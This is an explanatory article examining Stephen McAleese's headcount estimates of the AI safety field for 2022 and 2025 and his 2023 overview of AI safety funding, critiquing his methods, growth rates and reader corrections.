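# Stephen McAleese's estimates of AI safety funding and the size of the field

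## The 2022 count: about 400 people

Stephen McAleese is a software engineer from Ireland who writes about artificial intelligence and its risks on three connected websites. LessWrong is a discussion board for people interested in rationality and AI, the Alignment Forum is its more technical sister site, and the Effective Altruism Forum is where people debate how to do the most good with limited money and time. His posts go back to June 2022. The best known estimate how many people work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI and how much funding they receive, neither of which is covered by official statistics. He estimated that there were about 400 such people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025.

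McAleese published the first count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, on 28 September 2022. The purpose was to measure neglectedness, the effective altruists' term for how few people or dollars a problem already gets. Neglectedness matters on the assumption that returns diminish, with early researchers taking the most promising questions and later ones working on what remains. McAleese stated a strong version of this assumption, that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. Taken literally, this means the value of an extra person is proportional to 1/N when N people are already at work, so someone who believed N was 100 would value a new recruit four times as highly as someone who believed it was 400. Few people would apply the formula that precisely, but it explains why people cared about the number.

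McAleese used "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably to mean work done to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This definition excludes the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. He counted anyone doing the work as a "researcher", including engineers and analysts. Technical research covers machine-learning experiments and conceptual work on making AI systems safe. Non-technical research covers governance, policy and "meta-level" work, a category in which he included his own post. He counted researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working 20 hours a week make one researcher. This is slightly inconsistent with his statement that he would count only people who work on AI safety full-time. When a reader queried his figure for the research group Epoch AI, he proposed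 counting each part-timer there as half a person.

McAleese listed earlier estimates by other people. A Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated on Twitter in 2022 that there were ten groups of about ten people, up from 30 people in 2017. Two forum posts from 2022 gave estimates of 150 and 100 to 200. 80,000 Hours estimated 300, including people doing non-technical work, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The highest estimate was that 450 of the roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021.

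Some of this rested on very little evidence. The range of 100 to 200 comes from *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022). A footnote lists the figures behind it: "fewer than 100" for 2017, "around 50" for 2018, 430 survey respondents working on AI (governance people included), and nearly 100 facilitators on a course, most of whom did not do technical safety research.

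### Adding up the organizations

McAleese called his method an organizational estimate. He listed the organizations working on AI safety, estimated the relevant staff at each, and added up the results. He ranked his four kinds of source for staff numbers from most to least reliable: web pages listing an organization's researchers, people who worked there, publications and posts that he scraped and analysed, and LinkedIn's figures for company size. Each entry has a point estimate, a 95% range, and a label (high, medium or low) for how much information he had and how confident he was.

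| Row | Confidence | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | Medium | 80 | 15–150 |
| Centre for Human-Compatible AI | Medium | 25 | 5–50 |
| OpenAI | Medium | 20 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | Medium | 20 | 5–60 |
| Anthropic | Low | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | High | 12 | 10–20 |
| Alignment Research Center | High | 2 | 2–5 |
| All 22 technical rows | Medium | 277 | 99–558 |
| All 13 non-technical rows | Medium | 86 | 41–203 |

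The largest row, "Other", counts 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum and worked at none of the listed organizations. They are independent researchers such as John Wentworth, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students. The row has more people than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and makes up 29% of the technical total.

The two tables sum to 363 people, with a range of 140 to 761. McAleese rounded to 300 technical researchers, 100 non-technical and 400 overall. The rounding adds 37 people, almost as many as he counted doing technical work at OpenAI and DeepMind combined. In his conclusions, he called "around 100" the right order-of-magnitude estimate, "to be conservative". This is odd, because 363 is closer to 1,000 than to 100 on a logarithmic scale.

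### How wide the range should be

McAleese got 99 and 558 by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds. That is correct only if every estimate is off in the same direction and by the full extent of its range. If the errors were independent, many would cancel. The usual method in that case is to square the distance from each row's estimate to its bound, add the squares and take the square root. McAleese did not do this calculation, but applying it to his table gives a distance of about 74 people on the low side and 97 on the high side, for a range of roughly 203 to 374 for the technical count. The "Other" row still accounts for more than three quarters of the squared error on the low side and about half on the high side.

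The true range is probably not 203 to 374, because many of the errors have a common cause. For example, counting doctoral students as researchers raises the estimates for the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, the three rows for individual professors' groups and much of "Other". For DeepMind, McAleese counted the distinct authors on papers tagged as safety work, and for OpenAI he picked out the safety papers by hand and counted their authors. Both rows could be too high because a person can be an author on a safety paper but spend most of the year on something else. The total could also be too low, since McAleese warned that he had probably missed some organizations, and no row's range allows for that.

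If the errors in every pair of rows had a correlation of 0.5, the range would be roughly 140 to 490, but nobody knows the actual correlation. McAleese's published range is arithmetically too wide, but it is a better guide than the narrow one, which leaves out uncertainty about who counts as a researcher.

### The growth curve

McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing. He had no headcounts for earlier years, so he assumed that each organization's staff had grown linearly from zero in its founding year to its 2022 size. For example, he dated DeepMind to 2012 and put its 2022 staff at 20 researchers, which implies 10 in 2017. He then added up the organizations' staff for each year since 2000 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rises by about 28% a year.

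The reconstruction is cruder than the percentage suggests, though not unreasonable. Applying the rule to his table gives about 40 researchers for 2017, close to Todd's 30. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) gives "very roughly" 20 for the end of 2016. But the table omits any organizations that had closed by 2022, which makes the early field look smaller and its growth faster. Six of the 18 rows also start in 2022, so their 40 researchers all appear in the last year of the series.

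The curve also differs from his own count, giving about 200 for 2022 where his main table gives 277. Part of the gap exists because he revised the main table after publication but didn't update the growth table, whose rows still sum to 237. The rest comes from the fit, since the smooth curve runs below the final jump in the data.

In one passage the curve reaches 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, but in the conclusions McAleese wrote that the number would rise from about 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030. The later date requires growth of only 16% a year; at 28%, the field would reach 1,000 in about five years. He gave the overall trend as "about 10-30% per year", which covers both rates. He expected the trend to continue because money and interest were increasing and because AI systems would come to resemble the first human-level ones more closely, making safety experiments easier to run.

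### Would more people mean more research?

To get from headcount to output, McAleese used Lotka's law, a regularity in how many articles the members of a field publish. In symbols it is Y = C / Xⁿ. Here Y is the number of researchers who have published X articles, C is the number who have published exactly one, and n is a constant, usually about 2. For six months of Alignment Forum posts he found that n = 2.3 fitted best, with C = 80. The law then gives:

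- 80 people with one post each, for 80 posts
- 80 / 2^2.3, or about 16 people, with two posts each, for 32 posts
- 80 / 3^2.3, or about 6 people, with three posts each, for 18 posts

These terms come to 130 posts, and the series goes on through the rarer, more prolific authors.

McAleese then doubled C and reported that the number of posts doubled too. Total output under the law is C × (1 + 2^−1.3 + 3^−1.3 + …), so twice the people must produce twice the posts if n stays fixed. Fixing n assumes that newcomers are spread between prolific and occasional authors exactly as the existing researchers are. If the newcomers wrote less, n would rise and output would less than double. His projection that five times the researchers would produce five times the papers therefore assumes proportional growth rather than establishing it.

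A year later, McAleese passed on a figure to a reader showing that articles on the Alignment Forum and relevant preprints had risen from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. This more than twentyfold rise fits poorly with 28% annual growth in researchers, which would multiply their number by about 3.4 over five years. The two are hard to compare because the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018 and a forum post takes less work than a paper. The number of posts can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the number of researchers. McAleese cautioned that more posts do not necessarily mean faster progress, and thought extra people would help most where researchers could split a large problem into parts.

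An earlier version of the passage relied on Price's law, which says that half of a field's contributions come from a number of contributors equal to the square root of the total. McAleese had concluded that output would grow only linearly while the number of researchers grew exponentially. A reader, David M. Perlman, pointed out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential, with half the growth rate. Another reader, puffymist, recommended Lotka's law as more accurate, and McAleese rewrote the section within days. He still applied Price's law in an August 2023 comment, writing that if 400 people worked on AI safety, 20 of them might well be making half the contributions.

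### What readers changed

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* has had many edits, including one concerning Lotka's law. The comments under it served as an informal audit and substantially shaped the current tables.

The non-technical table drew the most criticism. A commenter named Mauricio argued that its total, then 93, should be about 55. McAleese deleted two organizations that had no full-time researchers, cut Epoch AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 10 to 4 each, reduced two more rows, and moved GoodAI, a Czech company, to the technical table. These changes removed 40 people. Over the same few days, he added the think tank Rethink Priorities, the funder Open Philanthropy and an "Other" row, and doubled OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 to 10 each, which added 33. The total therefore fell only to 86, although Mauricio had been right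 about most of the rows. McAleese kept the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, at 10, although Mauricio had it "on good word" that the number of safety-focused researchers there was well below that.

Thomas Kwa noticed double counting in the technical estimate. McAleese had counted Alignment Forum authors as a separate group, but Kwa went through the year's top posts and found that four or five of the leading authors already worked at listed organizations. McAleese then looked up every author from the previous six months by hand, which produced the "Other" figure of 80. This was probably the most valuable correction, because so much of the total depends on that figure.

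Estimates for the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, varied widely with the definition of who counted as working on AI safety, and better data would not have resolved the difference. McAleese first estimated 30 people. One LessWrong reader could find perhaps six who did recognizable alignment research. McAleese then counted 40 people on the centre's website, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and settled on 25.

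Readers also discussed the rival estimates. One reader, jskatt, had checked AI Watch, the database behind the 80,000 Hours figure of 300, and called it "very bad" because it lacked several well-known researchers and, as far as jskatt could tell, whole organizations, including Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. Todd wrote that his Twitter figure of 100 had been off the top of his head and a year out of date. His newer estimate was 300 technical researchers, which he thought more likely too high than too low. The agreement is encouraging, but two people applying similar definitions to the same small community would tend to reach similar figures.

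### Where the number went

Other writers quickly adopted the figure, and some apparent confirmation of it is repetition. The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, where Benjamin Hilton raised the charity's estimate from 300 to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). He made three estimates and took their geometric mean. The first, from AI Watch, had means of 196 technical and 151 governance workers. The second, adapted from an earlier count by Gavin Leech, which included more of academia, had 580 and 100. The third was McAleese's own, lightly recategorized, with 267 and 81.

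80,000 Hours included McAleese's numbers in the average behind its own estimate of 400, so the two estimates are not independent. Without his numbers, the same averaging gives about 460, which is reassuringly close, though the technical estimates being averaged differ by a factor of three. Hilton said that the work had taken about two days and that the change from 300 to 400 reflected a better estimate, not a bigger field. He also doubted that the difference should change anyone's decisions, because the field was small either way. A commenter asked how big the charity thought the field should be, since readers could not tell whether it wanted 500 people or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand seemed the minimum, judging by what comparable problems had needed in the past.

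In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared at least 100,000 people working on machine learning with 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of about 300 to 1. He found the 300 plausible "if we're counting generously", and put OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems at about seven people, while McAleese had estimated 20 technical safety researchers across the whole company. The 100,000 is an even looser estimate, which Aschenbrenner extrapolated from the 30,000 people who attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021. McAleese had already objected to Todd's use of the same figure, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers, and he thought there were far fewer of them. The ratio therefore uses a much broader definition for other machine-learning work than for safety work.

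Two weeks after McAleese's post, State of AI (2022), an annual review of the industry, also gave an estimate of 300, but for safety researchers "at large AI labs", up from under 100 the year before. Nothing shows that the review took its number from him. McAleese's tables have 55 technical researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two estimates cannot both be right unless their definitions of safety research or large labs are very different.

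In March 2024, an Effective Altruism Forum user called Vaipan asked what had happened to the claim, which Vaipan dated to 2020, that "only 400 people" worked in AI safety and governance, and whether anyone had updated it now that there were so many new organizations. McAleese replied that he had made the estimate in 2022, and he used his growth model to update it from 400 to about 580, assuming a year and a half of growth at 28% a year. He had fitted that rate to technical researchers only but was now applying it to everyone. He added that academia had probably grown faster than the new organizations, so the true figure could be much higher. He later returned to the thread to post his 2025 figure of 1,100, which has since replaced 400 as the number people cite. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a figure of "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand" people working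 on existential risks from AI, and compares it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy.

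## The 2025 recount: about 1,100 people

In September 2025 McAleese published *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* to replace his 2022 count. He estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in the earlier count. He again added up estimates for individual organizations. He found the organizations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that runs many searches and summarizes the results. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, gave him more data. McAleese then visited the organizations' websites and estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. He described each final figure as an "intuitive guess".

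The 2025 tables omit the range and confidence label that the 2022 tables gave for every row, so readers can't tell whether a number was taken from a team page or is a guess about a group inside a large company.

The post has two versions. The earlier one, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 620 technical FTEs and 489 non-technical, while the later one, on LessWrong, gives 604 and 500. Both totals round to 1,100. The technical figure fell because a reader noticed that the table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese said this was a mistake, and the table now has a single row of 30. That removes 20 people, but the technical total fell by only 16 because the old rows added up to four more than the printed total.

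The non-technical figure rose when the number of organizations went from 45 to 49. Another copy of the Effective Altruism Forum post has the same new figures. The printed table still has 45 rows and 489 people, so it doesn't show the four added organizations.

### Where the people work

| Technical | FTEs | Non-technical | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
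| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| METR | 31 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Apart Research | 30 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 20 |
| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |
| MATS | 20 | Pause AI | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | The Future Society | 18 |
| All active organizations | 604 | All 45 listed organizations | 489 |

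The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the largest employer, with 75 people across the two lists. The institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together account for about one person in eight. None of the three existed at the time of the first count. Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have only 90 technical people, 15% of the technical total.

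McAleese assigned each technical organization to one category. He wrote that the three largest categories, by both organizations and FTEs, were miscellaneous research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). This is correct for organizations, with 15, 14 and 10 active ones respectively. The order by people in his table is different, with 190 in miscellaneous research, 122 in interpretability, 100 in evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and 82 in language-model safety. The categories are also imprecise, since all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers.

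### A rule that raises the past

McAleese plotted the number of active organizations and FTEs for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted curves to them. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted best, with organizations growing 24% a year and FTEs 21%. At those rates, the number of organizations doubles in a little over three years and the number of FTEs in a little under four.

McAleese had no staff numbers for past years, so he estimated them. In 2022 he had assumed that each organization grew steadily from zero. In 2025 he made the simpler assumption that each had been its present size since its founding. DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the table, so it counts as 30 people in 2010, the year it started.

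A LessWrong reader who had been around in 2015 thought the resulting figure for that year, about 50, was too high. He would have guessed at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed and said it might be more realistic to start each organization at one person and let it grow in a straight line, although that would be wrong for organizations that grow quickly and then level off. He did not rerun the numbers. Applying both rules to his table, and assuming that closed organizations reached their listed size in their last year, gives roughly the following technical totals:

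| Year | Full size from the founding year | One person at founding, then steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

The second rule fits the reader's memory of 2015 much better. It also changes the growth rate, since going from 50 people to 604 in 15 years takes 18% a year, while going from 9 to 604 takes 32%. McAleese counted 197 people at named organizations in 2022, which is closer to the 158 in that year's row than to the 386, though his first list was missing some organizations. The published 21% is therefore probably too low for the field's annual growth since 2010.

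Under the full-size rule, the total can rise only when a new organization appears. One reader thought the 2025 point made the curve seem to level off. McAleese replied that it was only September and that more new organizations would appear before the end of the year. That partly explains the flattening, but the organizations founded in 2025 add 24 people and the three that closed in 2024 remove 25, so the line would look flat however many people the existing organizations had hired.

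For non-technical work, McAleese found that a straight line fitted well, and he described the growth as approximately 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage rate falls as the field grows. For example, 30 extra people are 30% growth in a field of 100 but 6% in a field of 500.

The 30% is probably the average annual growth rate between the first and last years. His table lists 10 non-technical people in 2010, all at DeepMind, and 489 in 2025, which gives 30% a year compounded. If DeepMind had started with one governance researcher instead of ten, the same calculation would give 51%.

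McAleese also compared his new count of 604 technical FTEs with his 2022 model's forecast for 2025, which was 484, about 20% lower. This is a decent result for a three-year forecast, though the new count is also his own estimate, made with a longer list. Most of the error came from the starting point. At 28% annual growth, reaching 484 in 2025 implies about 230 people in 2022, but his main table had 277. Starting from 277, the same rate gives 581, only 4% below the new count.

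The field outgrew the forecast, yet the fitted growth rate fell from 28% to 21%. The change of rule explains most of this discrepancy, since it raised the counts for early years far more than those for recent ones. Even at 21% growth, the technical total would pass 1,000 in 2028, the same year as on the old curve.

### Comparing the two counts

Comparing McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts also gives a growth rate, without any rule about the past. Technical FTEs grew from 277 to 604, about 30% a year. But the 277 included 80 people in the "Other" row, which the 2025 table does not have. Without them, the 2022 count is 197 and growth is 45% a year.

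A row-by-row comparison of the two technical tables shows that most of the extra people work at organizations that weren't in the first table. The 21 organizations named in 2022 grew from 197 people to about 223, an increase of only 4% a year. Anthropic went from 15 to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, but three organizations closed and several others shrank, at least on paper. About 240 people work at organizations founded since 2022. The remaining 140 or so work at organizations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the first table, including the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the open-source research group EleutherAI.

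Those 140 people make the 45% figure doubtful, because it counts nobody at their organizations in 2022. If those organizations had all been at their present size then, the 2022 figure would have been about 340 and growth since then about 21% a year. The true rate for technical organizations is probably between 21% and 45%. The old "Other" row doesn't show where in that range it falls, because the row included MATS trainees and doctoral students, and some people like them are now counted in separate rows.

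The non-technical counts are harder to compare. Going from 86 people to 500 would be growth of about 80% a year, but much of the increase comes from counting more broadly. Of the 489 people in the printed table, 166 work at organizations that were also in the 2022 table, which listed 76 people at them. Another 195 are in organizations or programmes dated 2023 or later. The other 128 work at organizations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese had left out. These include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, with 15 people each. Both do a lot of work on the present-day effects of AI, which his 2022 definition excluded.

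As separate evidence of growth, he cited the number of researchers using the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, which rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 by 2025. This rise is similar in size to the one in his table, but researchers choose their own tags, and this one also covers work unrelated to existential risk.

McAleese's 2025 post does not define AI safety, and one reader asked him to add a definition. Another asked whether the count covered only misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. McAleese replied that the technical list also covered misuse.

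### What readers objected to

A researcher at the Centre for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley argued that McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organizations rather than the people working on AI safety. Many academics do safety research without using the label or belonging to a safety organization. Some staff at safety organizations do other work, but the researcher expected the uncounted safety researchers to outnumber them. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at safety organizations as a proxy for the number working on safety. He said, for example, that someone who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods would not appear in his count. He said he might add an "Other" category, which would bring back the row he had dropped.

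The same researcher said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "safety" in their names. The technical table lists one obviously Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University. The researcher also put the Berkeley centre at about 18 technical FTEs, compared with McAleese's 10. McAleese asked readers to send him organizations he had missed.

McAleese's figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, by contrast, was too high. He listed 25 people, but someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would be about six people. The 2022 table listed four. The commenter expected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as Ada Lovelace, and could not see why DeepMind was on the non-technical list when other leading AI companies were not. (OpenAI was in fact listed, but Anthropic was not.) McAleese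 replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organization's staff worked on safety. He said he could lower the Leverhulme figure and would add more companies.

Several readers thought the figures for the big companies were too small. One put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the table. McAleese said he had looked at the companies' research agendas and publications and counted teams working full-time on safety or interpretability. He accepted that his estimates could be too low, because the companies were growing fast and many of their staff might work on safety some of the time.

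A reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept going up. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 recount put the 2016 figure at more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people he had missed in earlier years, he was probably missing people now too, perhaps enough to add 50 to 100% to the total. McAleese replied that he had included more organizations and had also changed his rule for estimating past years.

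The rule explains nearly all of the difference for 2016, since the new figure falls to about 34 if each organization is assumed to have grown steadily from one person. The roughly 140 people at organizations that the first technical count missed are better support for the reader's suspicion. They equal about half of the 277 people McAleese counted in 2022, although some of those organizations were smaller then and some of the people may have been counted under "Other". An undercount of 50% in 2025 is quite believable, but the past revisions don't provide enough evidence for one of 100%.

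Another reader worried that capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, was growing faster than safety research. OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the number of machine-learning papers was doubling roughly every two years. The reader took this to mean that capabilities research was growing 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21 to 24% for safety. The gap may not be real, because the two technical counts are compatible with annual growth anywhere from 21% to 45%, and a company's headcount includes many people who do no research. In absolute numbers, OpenAI alone added more than four times as many people as worked in the technical safety field in 2025.

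### How many people would be enough?

One reader set the 1,100 beside the 690,900 full-time equivalents in British "green jobs" in 2023. Another objected that most of those are not research jobs. McAleese thought it was hard to choose a fair comparison, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of universal gravitation took one. He preferred recent technical projects with a specific goal, and got rough figures for them from ChatGPT with web search:

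- the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000 researchers and 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics
- the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers at some 20 major centres
- the ITER fusion experiment, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists and 5,000 people in all
- the particle-physics laboratory CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, with about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere

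McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. This modest claim is probably true, but it is weak evidence about how many people AI safety needs. Three of the four projects are famous because they worked, and ITER has yet to produce fusion. All four also began with a fairly clear idea of what success would look like, which AI safety researchers still disagree about. A reader made the more practical objection that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. If it grows 21% a year, the technical field will not reach 3,000 people until about 2034.

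### Other estimates

80,000 Hours used McAleese's first count in its own and now cites his second. Its article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the 1,100 figure but says it may be an undercount, because it covers only organizations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. This is a little unfair, since the list also includes organizations like AI Now that don't brand themselves that way. 80,000 Hours' own estimate is that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, not all of them on the risk from power-seeking AI. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also written for 80,000 Hours, repeats this estimate and the same reason for thinking 1,100 may be too low. Neither article provides a tally to support the larger number.

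Benjamin Todd, the charity's co-founder, gave a similar answer to a reader of his newsletter. For misalignment alone, he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", based on his knowledge of the organizations. He is hardly an independent source for the charity's figure, and "thousands" is vague enough to fit a total only slightly larger than McAleese's.

Differences in definition could explain most of the gap. If McAleese missed a third of the field, the total would be about 1,650, and if he missed half, it would be about 2,200. Support staff could add many more. 80,000 Hours' 2023 estimate included 400 people, plus a very uncertain 800 in "complementary roles". McAleese's 2025 table already includes some people in such roles, so applying the same two-to-one ratio to his total would add too many.

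The total depends just as much on whether ordinary work at AI companies is counted. Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety for 2025 included the teams that adjust a model's behaviour after its main training, and put them at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". McAleese counts 604 people in the whole technical field and only 90 at the four largest companies on his list. The teams Arb included do make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some researchers expect such methods to keep working as AI improves. But much of their job is to make a product more useful, so a count of people trying to prevent a catastrophe would probably leave most of them out.

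Other growth figures are close to McAleese's. The *Methodology* page of the Arb Research review puts the field's growth at around 20% a year but shows no calculation. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that "deployed research talent" was growing by 25% a year while applications to MATS were growing by 80%. Kidd's figures are weaker support than they look, because he had supplied data for McAleese's count and his article links to it. Todd said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, unpublished estimates of the field's size from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

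## The 2023 funding overview

After estimating the number of people in the field, McAleese wrote about its funding in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in July 2023. He wanted people who might work on AI safety to know who could pay them. He also estimated how much funding the field received in total.

He revised the post in January 2024 and January 2025, and it now mixes figures from different dates. The bar chart near the top runs to 2024, but the descriptions of the individual funds stop at 2023. The estimate for AI companies uses staff numbers from 2023, when Anthropic had 164 employees. The statement that funding had grown by about $13 million a year on average is unchanged from the 2023 version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, despite the newer data. His 2024 figures for each fund appear only in a comment he left on LessWrong.

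McAleese began with other people's totals: about $9 million in 2017, about $40 million in 2019 (from 80,000 Hours), and between $10 million and $50 million in 2020 (from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*). The 2017 figure was a forecast from a February 2017 guest post, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". The post has firmer figures of $1.75 million for 2014 and about $6.6 million for 2016.

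### Adding up the grants

McAleese went through the public grant databases of the main funders, picked out the AI safety grants and added them up by year. As in his 2022 headcount, he left out near-term concerns such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

Some funders give to other funders, so adding up all their grants can count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, gave $3.1 million in 2023 to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants. McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF to avoid counting them again when the LTFF granted the money out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant-making process funded mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has also given to the LTFF, but McAleese doesn't mention removing those gifts.

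McAleese counted each grant in full in the year it was awarded. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Human-Compatible AI $11 million in 2021 to cover five years, and he counted all of it in 2021. This makes the yearly totals fluctuate. One reader listed them as about $43 million in 2017, $4 million in 2018 and $64 million in 2019. AI Impacts tried to count money in the year the work happened, which probably explains much of the gap between its $9 million for 2017 and his $43 million.

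To smooth out the jumps, McAleese used an exponential moving average:

Sₜ = αFₜ + (1 − α)Sₜ₋₁

Here Fₜ is the funding in year t, Sₜ is the smoothed value, and α is the weight on the latest year. An average over roughly N years uses α = 2/(N + 1). The same reader noticed that McAleese's weights didn't fit the three-year average he seemed to want. McAleese calculated that his α of 0.33 gave a five-year average, and changed it to 0.4, which gives a four-year average.

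### The main funders

| Fund | AI safety grants in 2023 | Median AI safety grant, all years |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | $100,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | $25,000 |

The median grant sizes reflect the kinds of recipients each fund supported. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, mostly supported established organizations, such as Epoch AI ($6.9 million in 2023) and the Center for AI Safety ($4 million). SFF gave smaller grants to similar organizations, including $882,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The LTFF's typical grant of $25,000 would support one person for a few months of study, a career change or independent research.

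Open Philanthropy's average grant was $1.67 million, more than six times its median, so a few very large grants make up much of its total. Dividing each fund's all-time AI safety spending by its average grant gives about 200 grants for Open Philanthropy and slightly fewer for SFF, so the difference in their spending came almost entirely from the size of their grants.

The amounts also changed a lot from year to year. According to the earlier version of the post, Open Philanthropy gave $73 million in 2022, SFF gave $7 million and the LTFF gave about $5 million. Together they gave about $85 million in 2022 and $80 million in 2023.

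The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a fourth large funder in 2022. It opened in February and shut down in November when FTX went bankrupt, but it still gave more to AI safety than SFF did all year. Its grants included $5 million to Ought, a non-profit, to build a research tool called Elicit, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. The bankruptcy process forced many recipients to return later donations, so McAleese left out all donations after 1 August.

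McAleese gives two totals for the FTX fund, $20 million from February to June and $32 million from February to August. He doesn't reconcile them, but both could be right if the fund granted $12 million after June. His chart probably uses the larger figure, because the four funds then add up to $117 million for 2022, close to the nearly $119 million in the reader's list. With the smaller figure they add up to only $105 million. He warned that he may have counted too many grants, since FTX may not have honoured all of them. By his numbers, the loss of FTX cut the main funds' total from about $117 million in 2022 to $80 million in 2023.

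### What companies spend

AI companies pay for safety research out of investment and revenue, so their spending doesn't appear in any grant database. McAleese estimated what their safety teams would cost as non-profits by multiplying each team's size by the median salary, and then by about two to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The factor of two is a rule of thumb based on two non-profits' tax returns. Total spending was 1.6 times the wage bill at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood Research.

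For Anthropic, McAleese assumed 10 to 40 safety staff, a median salary of $360,000 and a total cost of $600,000 each, although his rule of doubling the salary would give $720,000. With 25 people, the middle of the range, the team would cost $15 million a year. The same calculation gives about $7.5 million for OpenAI, $5 million for DeepMind and $3 million for Conjecture, a London start-up. These add up to about $30 million, while McAleese's figure of $32 million comes from Guesstimate, an online tool that draws random values from each range thousands of times and adds up the results.

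Guesstimate gave a range of $19 million to $54 million. This method is better than the one in his 2022 headcount, which would give $12 million to $73 million here. But an error in the overhead factor would push the estimates for all four companies in the same direction. Using the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ratio for every company gives about $27 million, and using Redwood's gives about $55 million, just above the top of his range.

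McAleese thought the $32 million estimate was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends much more on computing than Redwood does. The estimate is also out of date, since the 90 technical safety staff he counted at four large companies in 2025 would cost $54 million at $600,000 each. But measuring companies' effort by their spending can overstate it. AI Impacts pointed out that a researcher who moves from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI may cost about ten times as much without having ten times the impact.

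### What universities spend

McAleese's best guess for academic funding was $1 million in a normal year. For 2023, he added $10 million from a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme on safe machine learning, for a total of $11 million. His range for academic funding was $220,000 to $64 million.

The range is so wide because people disagree about which academics to count. The lower bound includes only those connected to effective altruism. The upper bound also includes academics outside that movement, whose work on topics such as robustness and transparency may help with existential risk without being aimed at it. Gavin Leech had argued that academia is so large that such work, even heavily discounted, contributes about as much as effective altruists do. McAleese said he used a low figure because effective altruist funders already pay for most of the university groups that focus on AI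 safety, and he had counted that money elsewhere.

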